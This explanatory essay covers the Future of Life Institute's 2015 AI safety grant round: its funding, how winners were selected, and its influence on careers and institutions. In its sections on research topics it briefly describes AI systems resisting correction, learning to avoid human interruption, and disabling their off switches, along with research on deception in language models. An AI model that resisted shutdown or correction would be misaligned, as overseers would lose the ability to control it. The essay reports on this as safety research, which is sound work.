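# The influence and criticism of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants

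## What the 2015 grants were and who chose them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 it opened a competition for research grants in AI safety, the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want and keep them from causing harm. On 1 July it named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the rest from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving. In *Our history*, FLI describes the 2015 round as the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for safe and beneficial AI. It ran further competitions in 2018 and 2021.

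### The conference, the letter and the pledge

FLI was less than a year old when the competition opened. Its five founders included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who served as its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to FLI's *About us* page, volunteers ran the organisation at first, and another founder, Victoria Krakovna, coordinated them. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, but at the end of the year Tegmark still described the team as almost all volunteers in its annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015).

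The grants grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people attended. The programme, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), ranged from labour economics and legal liability to the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Musk spoke in the session on that last topic. FLI kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission. The guests included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, along with people who had warned for years about machines smarter than humans, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The group photograph includes 13 of the 37 people who would lead the projects that won grants that July.

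An open letter followed within days. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January and gives just over 70 early signatories; by the end of the year there were more than 8,600. The text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", refers to "potential pitfalls", and does not mention human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading neural network researchers, signed it.

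Musk announced a $10 million donation on 15 January and gave the letter as the reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reprinted the statement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". CSER (2015) reported the same day that a majority of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. Open Philanthropy, whose staff had attended the conference, later credited it with attracting prominent people who had shown no earlier interest in AI safety, and with raising the private money behind the grants.

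On 22 January, a week after the pledge, FLI issued its request for proposals (RFP). The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) sets out the terms. FLI would give about $6 million in this first wave, through project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and centre grants of up to $1.5 million. Research to make AI more capable did not qualify. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Applicants could meet this test by studying such advanced systems directly or by solving a nearer-term problem whose solution looked like a first step. FLI expected, "very roughly", to spend half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education.

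### The awards and the money

Announcements of the round refer interchangeably to 37 projects, 37 research teams and 37 researchers. The annual report's list of awards shows that the 37 grants were of three kinds, only one of which was a research project in the ordinary sense.

| Kind of award | Number | Total recommended | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
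| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

Grants for research projects ranged from $20,000, for a study of how AI systems might learn human values by forming concepts as people do, to $342,727, for work led by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The only centre funded was a joint Oxford and Cambridge venture on AI policy, led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the award at £1 million and named the recipients as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. The four remaining grants paid for a series of workshops on controlling autonomous machines, a one-day summit on AI and the future of work, a workshop in reasoning skills for AI students, and a summer programme for gifted high-school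 students. Together, education and conferences received less than half the share FLI had tentatively planned for education alone.

Sources give different totals for the programme, mostly because they count different things. Musk pledged $10 million, of which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set aside about $6 million for the 2015 round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Musk's full pledge and Open Philanthropy's addition come to $11,186,000, which explains the title of FLI's July announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The money available for the 2015 round comes to $7,186,000, which explains the "about $7 million" in the body of that announcement and roughly matches the $7.1 million in the annual report. FLI planned to spend the other $4 million of Musk's donation later, on whichever areas turned out most promising.

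The itemised awards add up to nearly half a million dollars less than the money available. The Future of Life Institute's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million, about $200,000 less than the itemised awards, and does not explain the difference. The later figure may count what grantees received, since the July amounts were recommendations and FLI paid multi-year grants one year at a time. FLI had warned applicants in *An International Request for Proposals* that a committee would probably cut some grants and decline to renew others. This explanation is a guess, but the difference is too small to affect any argument about the round's influence.

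Vanian (2015), in the *Fortune* article *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, wrongly reported that the whole $7 million came from Musk's $10 million. Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money available for the round.

### How the panel chose

The selection had two stages. Applicants for project grants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported at the end of that month that it had received about 300 applications, requesting some $100 million in total, and that expert reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to continue. These applicants, perhaps 75 of them, had until 17 May to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel met in late June to rank them and set the budgets. About one in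 eight of the initial applicants received a grant. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 1 September as the date for the first payments, seven months after the call.

FLI told reviewers to judge proposals by "expected positive impact per dollar". This included scientific merit, the chance of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, the likelihood that a project would open new lines of inquiry, and the part a grant might play in someone's career. Applicants needed no academic credentials. FLI kept the referees anonymous, as is usual, but described those in the first stage as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some people from industry.

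Open Philanthropy played an unusual role for a donor, because it helped shape the shortlist before committing any money. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the process. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-stage applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the organisation and later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives then sat in on the June meeting, focused on the proposals that could be funded only with the extra money, and settled on $1,186,000 as the additional amount needed to fund all the proposals the panel had rated strongest.

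The extra money also solved an accounting problem. FLI had to spend Musk's donation evenly, $2 million in each of three years. One-year projects drew only on the first year's money, so funding several of them would have used up that year's share and left some of the third year's unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such condition, and Lempel helped rework about ten budgets to fit the three-year schedule.

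Amodei also joined the review panel. In the first stage he argued for 11 proposals, ten of which advanced, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The panel funded four of the ten and rejected four; the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that none of the ten would have reached the second stage without Amodei. It also estimated that about eight of the 37 winners would have fallen below the funding line without its money, though FLI might have funded some of them by reducing other grants. These eight may include some of the four Amodei supported, so on these estimates Open Philanthropy's involvement decided at most about a dozen of the 37 awards. FLI's own process, with Musk's money, would have produced the other 25 or so.

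FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also advising it on which proposals were weak, and Open Philanthropy felt that these roles were in tension. It found the first-stage applications strong overall, but counted significantly fewer very strong ones than it had expected from FLI's poll of the reviewers. It also thought the timetable was compressed, and regretted that some good proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the stages.

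The field was small, and the people choosing the grants often knew the applicants. Russell and Francesca Rossi, then at the University of Padova, both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and received the two largest project grants. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the administration, was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which shared the centre grant. Open Philanthropy published a list of its own staff's ties to applicants, including friendships, shared houses and former jobs. These ties are not evidence of favouritism. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI and Rossi was president of the field's main international conference, so both would have been strong candidates in any competition. Open Philanthropy had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and it judged that the panel had chosen on quality, without undue preference for either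 mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. But it was a funder assessing a process it had taken part in, and FLI staff reviewed its write-up before publication. Outsiders cannot check its judgement because the referees are anonymous and the rejected proposals are confidential.

### The terms of the argument

One idea that recurs in arguments over the round is field-building, which is spending meant to bring people, standing and institutions to a research subject, beyond the results of the projects paid for. By this standard, a grant can succeed even if the resulting paper was forgettable, provided the professor who wrote it kept working on safety or trained students who did. Open Philanthropy reasoned this way when it decided to contribute. It wanted good projects to go ahead, and it also feared that talented applicants might take a rejection as a sign to avoid the subject.

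The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. If a government agency would have paid for the same work, the grant bought little new research, however good the work was. To guard against this, FLI used its RFP to ask for projects too speculative, too long-term or too far from the mainstream for conventional funders, and told applicants that it would refuse existing research programmes relabelled to fit the theme. Open Philanthropy still thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. AI safety as a field might also have grown after 2015 without any grants, but that is much harder to judge.

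Core alignment work is research on how to get AI systems much more capable than today's to pursue what people intend. In MIRI's $250,000 project, a clear example, researchers under Benja Fallenstein proposed to build simplified mathematical models of an agent that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. Russell's project and those led by Owain Evans at Oxford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley dealt with value learning, meaning methods by which an AI system infers what people want, for example from their behaviour. Evans's team started from the problem that the standard methods assume people choose optimally, when in fact they procrastinate and act on impulse.

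Near-term work concerns the reliability, law, ethics or economics of AI systems that exist or are close at hand. Examples include Michael Wellman's study of whether trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets and Peter Asaro's study of who is liable when an autonomous machine does damage. Many projects are harder to classify. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to develop systems that recognise situations their designers never anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a human for help. A self-driving car needs that ability, and so might a system far more capable than any in 2015. FLI had invited near-term projects that could serve as first steps towards long-term solutions, so estimates of how much money went to core alignment work depend a good deal on who classifies the projects.

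Supporters of the 2015 round say it made AI safety a respectable academic subject at very low cost and helped launch careers and institutions, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Critics reply that the total was small and split into small grants, that much of it went to near-term work, and that many of the winners would have done the same research anyway.

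## Whether the grants made AI safety respectable in academic machine learning

Supporters say that AI researchers before 2015 held back from safety work partly because they feared looking foolish. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, heard an example at FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017. He wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on the subject. The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

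If that story was typical, the field lacked common knowledge, because plenty of researchers took AI safety seriously but few knew that their colleagues did too. A grant competition can help create that knowledge, because awards are public and other experts have vetted the proposals. Alexander thought the Asilomar conference created common knowledge that alignment research was valuable, and participants' talk of their "lucrative grants" helped. He wrote, with a little amusement, that the conference did this "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

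Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference, and that by December the *Washington Post* was arguing that the movement had gone mainstream. In FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), Tegmark wrote that FLI had helped bring this about, and named the grants programme in the same sentence. FLI was judging its own work in both documents, so the claim needs independent support.

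### The society presidents

The supporters' best evidence that the grants had made AI safety respectable was the list of winners. It included Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society for AI researchers; Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a past president of the AAAI; and Francesca Rossi, who headed the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. All three gave statements for the Future of Life Institute's July announcement. Veloso, whose project was about getting AI systems to explain their decisions, was glad of the chance to make robots more transparent. Rossi called the programme "much needed" and said it filled a gap in international research funding. Dietterich said that early AI programs worked in settings such as chess, where all the relevant information was available,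 and that later ones used probability to handle known uncertainties. He said his own project, on unanticipated situations, would launch work on the "unknown unknowns".

Two weeks later Veloso and Dietterich joined Tegmark on American public radio, as guests of Ashbrook (2015), in *Managing The Artificial Intelligence Risk*.

None of the three statements mentioned machines smarter than people. Dietterich was wary of that subject. In comments soon after the awards, he welcomed the grants on AAAI's behalf and urged other funding agencies to join in, but he objected to an article about the programme on the technology site CNET, which he thought spread two misleading ideas. The first was that AI is less intelligent than humans today and will soon overtake them. Dietterich replied that intelligence is not a single quantity like temperature. Computers already beat people on some dimensions, lag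 far behind on others, and will probably pass people on many more, though perhaps not all. The second was that growing capability will be the main reason people lose control of AI systems. He accepted that this could happen, and that some of FLI's grantees would study it, but pointed out that ordinary software bugs can also cause a loss of control. He added that protecting computers against cyberattacks may make them harder to shut down when something goes wrong.

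Dietterich had held much the same view before he won a grant. Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* quotes him as saying that February that the three biggest risks of AI, or of any other software, were bugs, cyberattacks and user interface problems.

FLI would not have taken this as hostile, since Tegmark complained at the launch that the *Terminator* films distract people from the real issues. But it does limit what the presidents' support can prove. They vouched for research on reliable, transparent and cautious systems, the part of the programme closest to what their colleagues already did. Their example could reasonably persuade a young researcher that it was safe to take money labelled "AI safety", but not that the leaders of the field now shared Nick Bostrom's worries about superintelligence. The presidents were also eminent before FLI paid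 them anything, and Rossi already sat on its advisory board, so at least at first they gave the programme more standing than it gave them.

### Papers, workshops and government calls

Open Philanthropy reviewed the round in April 2017, about a year and a half into the projects. It believed the competition had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider safety work, made that work seem more legitimate and necessary, and opened lines of research for others to build on, but it was uncertain how large these benefits were. It thought its own money had probably added little to them, since the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

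To give a rough idea of how many researchers had encountered the subject, Open Philanthropy repeated the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) counts of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem. FLI says the grants paid for only 15 of the workshops. Grantees merely took part in most of the others, and active academics go to workshops whoever funds them. The annual report lists 42 publications, at least six of which are technical reports, working papers, preprints or manuscripts with no place of publication.

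Nine of the 42 papers appeared at machine learning conferences, whose audience matters most here, and a few of those were clearly about safety. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues studied how a robot could work with a person to discover what that person values. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind proposed a way to keep human interruptions from influencing what a system learns, so that it does not learn to avoid them. The connection to safety was less obvious in others, such as "Fourier analysis of hash functions for inference". FLI listed that paper because better guarantees on inference might one day make AI systems easier to verify. That may be true, but few people who heard the paper presented would have recognized it as AI safety research, so it can't have done much for the subject's reputation.

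The review's most concrete example was a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's top conferences. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, organised it with Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and two researchers from MIRI. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), the call for papers, invited work on making systems robust to unfamiliar or hostile inputs, helping them adapt when the world changes, and giving people ways to monitor them. The stated aim was to keep AI "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the wording of FLI's open letter. Two years earlier, it would have been hard to imagine MIRI organising an ICML workshop with the president-elect or president of AAAI.

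 Many academics had regarded MIRI's arguments as too far-fetched to discuss.

Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had been good for the field, though Steinhardt was one of its own technical advisers. It also said the grant had supported the event, and FLI says it co-organised and sponsored the workshop. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, describes Steinhardt's own award as $88,050 for a summer programme for gifted high-school students, so the workshop money did not come from that. The workshop led to a second, which Steinhardt and others ran that December at NIPS, another leading machine learning conference. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists 29 papers there.

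The review also pointed to the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of American computer science. In August 2015, eight weeks after the awards, NSF invited proposals on systems that monitor themselves, recognise their own limits and "behave as intended". Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's RFP. It understood that an NSF official had approached Russell partly because of the open letter, but it was not sure that the RFP had played any part. The effect was also modest. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) describes the invitation as "neither a special competition nor a new program", so the proposals had to compete for money in an existing budget. The episode is better evidence that Russell and the letter had influence than that the grants did.

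Open Philanthropy was even less sure whether the RFP had influenced a programme on "explainable artificial intelligence" at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It believed the programme might be related to the interest and press around the RFP, but had no specific information about a causal connection. It also had the impression that journalists had become more accurate and sympathetic about AI risk, but did not know how large this shift was or how much the RFP had contributed.

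### Who paid for academic safety research

Spending figures seem to offer firmer ground. Seb Farquhar, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. His essay, which also appeared as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), credits FLI's grants with having "triggered growth in smaller-scale technical AI safety work" in 2016. FLI had funded the research project behind the essay. These are his estimates for technical work, in millions of dollars:

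| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Total | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 |

FLI's 2015 round funded 20 of the projects Farquhar lists under academic technical work for 2016, totaling about $1.16 million, or 95% of the category. The only other entry is $50,000 for Berkeley's new Center for Human-Compatible AI. With MIRI's award included, the round accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in all technical spending that year.

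These numbers are less independent than they appear, because Farquhar estimated what grantees spent rather than observing it. He assumed that each spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of its award in 2016, so the $1.16 million is mostly FLI's list of awards multiplied by 0.37. The zero for 2015 is also an assumption, though FLI had planned to make its first payments that September.

Farquhar's figure of zero for 2014 depends on what he counted. He left out research on verification, control and transparency by people outside the AI safety community, because he found its relevance and budgets hard to assess, but he included such research once FLI funded it. For example, his 2016 figures include a Carnegie Mellon project on verifying the software of physical machines, while his 2014 figures exclude similar government-funded work. He also classed the Future of Humanity Institute's entire budget as strategy,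 though he noted that it did a limited amount of technical work. Some of the increase from zero therefore comes from how he classified the work.

Even with these corrections, FLI was clearly the main funder of university research labelled as AI safety in 2016. Supporters can take this as a sign of how much the grants mattered, but it also counts against the claim that they made the subject respectable. If they had done so quickly, other funders should have started paying for the research, and in 2016 Farquhar found almost no others doing so in universities.

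### Other explanations for the change

Several other things happened at about the same time as the grants. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines much smarter than humans could be catastrophic, came out in 2014. Farquhar dates the field's growth from the book, as does Peter McCluskey in *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016). McCluskey, a blogger and occasional MIRI donor, wanted to explain why a MIRI talk in 2016 was hard to tell apart from one by a researcher with mainstream affiliations. He gave most of the credit to *Superintelligence*, which he said looked academic and neutral enough for people to feel comfortable citing it. He gave less credit to MIRI for moving closer to mainstream machine learning, and noted that OpenAI had been moving towards MIRI's concerns.

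McCluskey does not mention FLI or the grants. This is only slight evidence against the grants' influence, because he was looking at the change from MIRI's side and not from inside a computer science department. He also gave Paul Christiano, who held one of the 2015 grants, some credit for the shifts at both MIRI and OpenAI.

The case that the conference and the open letter made AI safety respectable is stronger than the case for the grants. Both came months before anyone won a grant, and the Open Philanthropy Project thought that many of the prominent newcomers at the conference took AI safety more seriously afterwards. About 300 teams had applied by March 2015, so many researchers were willing to work on the subject before FLI awarded any grants. The prospect of funding presumably explains part of that willingness, but an open call for applications has that effect regardless of who wins.

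Companies gave safety research a different kind of respectability by offering jobs in it. Farquhar estimated that DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together spent $700,000 on technical safety research in 2015 and $1.6 million in 2016, more than all universities in both years. He warned that these figures were very rough, that high salaries inflated them, and that several of the researchers had moved from non-profits and universities. Still, a doctoral student choosing a topic in 2016 could see that leading AI companies were hiring people to work on safety.

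In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper treated safety as a matter of preventing accidents in machine learning systems, set out five research problems, and suggested experiments on each. It contrasted this approach with the "more philosophical" work of MIRI. For machine learning researchers, it was probably a better introduction than anything the grants had produced by then, because it described problems they could start on with existing tools.

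But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had ties to the grants. According to its acknowledgements, FLI's grant supported Christiano, one of its authors. The other authors included Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who had sat on FLI's review panel. The paper also cites the open letter as an earlier call for research. It would very likely have existed without the grants, since Google Brain backed it and Christiano was only one of several authors. Credit is still hard to divide because a small group of people was behind most of the developments that might have made AI safety respectable.

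Publication counts do not separate the causes either. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research activity since 2015, which fits all of these explanations. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning, which had nothing to do with FLI. Open Philanthropy noted in 2015 that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects.

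Later publication data weaken the case that the grants, or any other event of 2015 and 2016, made AI safety respectable. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety made up 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35 papers) and 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300), with the jump coming in 2023–24. Silva, a critic of the field, describes it as having developed mainly outside universities. She defines safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems, and puts robustness and explanation in a separate category, where much of Dietterich's and Veloso's research would fall. But the data suggest that the kind of safety research that had once been taboo still had only slight acceptance at the main conferences five years after the awards.

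## Careers and institutions that followed, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The grants could have helped particular people and institutions get started, even if academic opinion changed slowly. The most prominent example is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell opened at Berkeley in August 2016, a little over a year after he won the round's largest project grant.

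### Russell's grant and the Berkeley centre

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI's launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, about 16 times the roughly $340,000 Russell received from FLI. Russell also received about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. The four grants total about $7.7 million, of which FLI provided about 4%.

The evidence suggests that CHAI could have opened without FLI's share of its funding, which makes that share less important. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had already committed most of his existing money, or soon would, and that he would not announce a centre "without substantial additional funding". It knew of nobody else who was likely to provide that soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but competition was stiff and the decision was months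 away. So CHAI needed Open Philanthropy's money to open in 2016. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) lists FLI among the centre's other funders, which seems to refer to the grant Russell already held.

Russell gave FLI some credit, telling it at CHAI's launch that the work it had funded was already producing "some surprising new ideas for what safe AI systems might look like". The events of the previous year support him, although people tend to be generous when they talk to a funder about its own grant. In spring 2016 Russell taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" with two Berkeley colleagues, Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan, and FLI lists it among the round's results. All three then helped found CHAI. The centre's name and part of its team therefore existed months before Open Philanthropy's grant, as did its best-known early idea.

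*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older form of value learning in which a machine infers people's goals by watching them act. A robot that adopted the goals it inferred from watching people make coffee would try to get coffee for itself. The older method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, which is often a poor way to teach. The paper recasts the problem as a game in which a human and a robot both score points according to the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows them down by watching, so both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns.

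One of the paper's examples shows how a person can get a better result by teaching a robot her preferences. She makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot then infers that she much prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The paper proves that her best strategy is to make one of each whenever she values paperclips between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The theory has a large practical gap, because its method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes that someone can program the human as well as the robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call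 "clearly infeasible in reality".

In his grant proposal, Russell promised "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which fits that description, first appeared in June 2016, two months before CHAI opened. Full proposals were due in May 2015, so Russell had the idea before FLI paid him anything, though the competition may have encouraged him to work it out. The paper's acknowledgements list FLI, CHAI, US military research programmes and a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars.

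Two later papers also acknowledge FLI, along with CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but the acknowledgements don't show how much of the work each funder paid for. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, examines when a robot would let a person turn it off. It finds that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure whether its plan is good, because the person's decision gives it information. This reason is weaker if the person often makes mistakes and stronger if the robot is more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes the robot useless. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the goal a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as something the machine should take literally.

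Other researchers extended the result in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), produced at a workshop linked to MIRI. They considered the original assumptions "typically not realistic", so their analysis covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human error.

The FLI grant gave Russell's team about a year's start on research that CHAI went on to develop. It may also have helped indirectly, since Open Philanthropy's staff saw Russell's plans while helping with the 2015 selection. But Open Philanthropy said it backed him because it thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any mainstream academic of similar seniority, and because it valued his reputation and skill as a communicator. It gave only a 50% chance that CHAI would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation two years later.

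CHAI became a training ground for the field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Dragan and Rohin Shah, a former CHAI doctoral student, among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind. FLI deserves some credit for such careers, but much less than Open Philanthropy, which paid for the centre.

### The Oxford and Cambridge centre

FLI itself tried to found an institution with a $1.5 million grant for Nick Bostrom's joint centre, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. The grant was more than four times the size of Russell's. The University of Oxford expected the money to make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. That institute was already ten years old, so the grant mostly enlarged an existing group.

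*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a profile that FLI later updated, describes work by Toby Ord, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who were all at the institute before 2015. It lists three papers from the centre's first year: Bostrom's paper on whether AI developers should share their work openly, Ord's draft on lessons from the atomic bomb, and a paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on interrupting AI systems safely. The centre also held two workshops. Some of its other projects were less related to AI policy, such as a study of where blockchain technology might be heading.

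The FLI centre's most lasting product was probably the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies can manage advanced AI. Bostrom ran it with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale. According to Kumar, GovAI was the main research programme to grow out of the centre. In March 2018 GovAI published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on China's national AI strategy. But the centre had promised in its proposal to develop policies for governments and industry to adopt. About three years later, Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, said the team still lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term. She put this down to how uncertain the subject was and how few people were working on it.

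GovAI, which FLI's largest grant helped start, left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. Its former host, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money. By then GovAI depended on other funders. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind, where Arb Research lists him among the safety staff.

Supporters could also point to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge announced in December 2015, five months after the FLI awards. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported that the centre had just over $15 million for ten years, with branches led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley. The centre planned to work closely with Bostrom's FLI-funded centre. *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* announced at least ten new postdoctoral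 jobs and praised Musk for "massively boosting this field" through the FLI programme.

That generous praise doesn't show that FLI's money led to the Leverhulme grant. CSER, which shared FLI's centre grant, developed the Leverhulme proposal, and an application for $15 million was probably well under way by July 2015. The FLI award may have reassured the trustees that other funders took the subject seriously. But the Leverhulme grant was ten times as large and lasted much longer than any FLI grant, so it was better suited to supporting research careers.

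### Six grantees

The effect of a grant on individual researchers depended a good deal on whether they already worked on safety. Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had already been writing about how to control advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) records his award as $50,000. He proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if asked, so that the operator needn't approve every decision. The system would have to predict the operator correctly, and the operator would need some way to oversee work too complicated to judge without help.

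Christiano became one of the field's most influential researchers. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him, he finished his doctorate in 2017, joined OpenAI, where he came to lead the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The FLI grant came early in his career and supported some of his work, including his part in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But he was already committed to the subject and the grant was only $50,000, so it is hard to credit it with what followed.

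Owain Evans was already at the Future of Humanity Institute when he received his grant, which paid for value-learning research that allowed for people's irrational choices. The team presented a paper in December 2015, three months after FLI had planned to make its first payments, so some of the research was probably under way before the money arrived. The grant also supported a free online textbook that explained the approach to other researchers. *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper from CHAI, cites one of the team's papers. FLI funded Evans again in 2018, and he later founded Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley that studies deception and other unwanted behaviour in language models.

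The clearest example of what a small grant could do is AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project to collect evidence about when advanced AI might arrive and how suddenly. The Future of Humanity Institute had given it $8,700 to last until September 2015, and Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that FLI's $49,310 would cover another year. Together the two grants paid for one part-time researcher, with a little left for workshops and the website. Grace wrote that AI Impacts was "no longer in urgent need of support". The project already existed, but FLI's grant may well have kept it going. The project's plans for the year included comparing the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies.

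Jacob Steinhardt's career is hard to credit to the grants, because his own grant paid for a high-school summer programme. But as a doctoral student at Stanford, he wrote a paper with Percy Liang that FLI lists among the round's results. He now runs a research group at Berkeley. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*, he previously worked for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy later gave his lab $100,000 for operations. Arb Research lists him as active in several areas of safety research in 2025. The summer programme can't explain any of this work, though Liang's grant might have contributed a little.

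Liang was a mainstream machine learning researcher at Stanford, so he is a better test of whether FLI drew in new people. His project aimed to make systems less sensitive to conditions unlike those they learned from, and able to detect when their assumptions no longer held. In his paper with Steinhardt, he estimated a system's error rate on new data without knowing the correct answers. Another paper described a language system that responds only when all interpretations consistent with its training give the same answer. Liang helped organise the 2016 ICML workshop and later directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which evaluates large AI models. He stayed close to the subject, but his FLI research also fitted within ordinary machine learning, so he might have done much of it without the grant.

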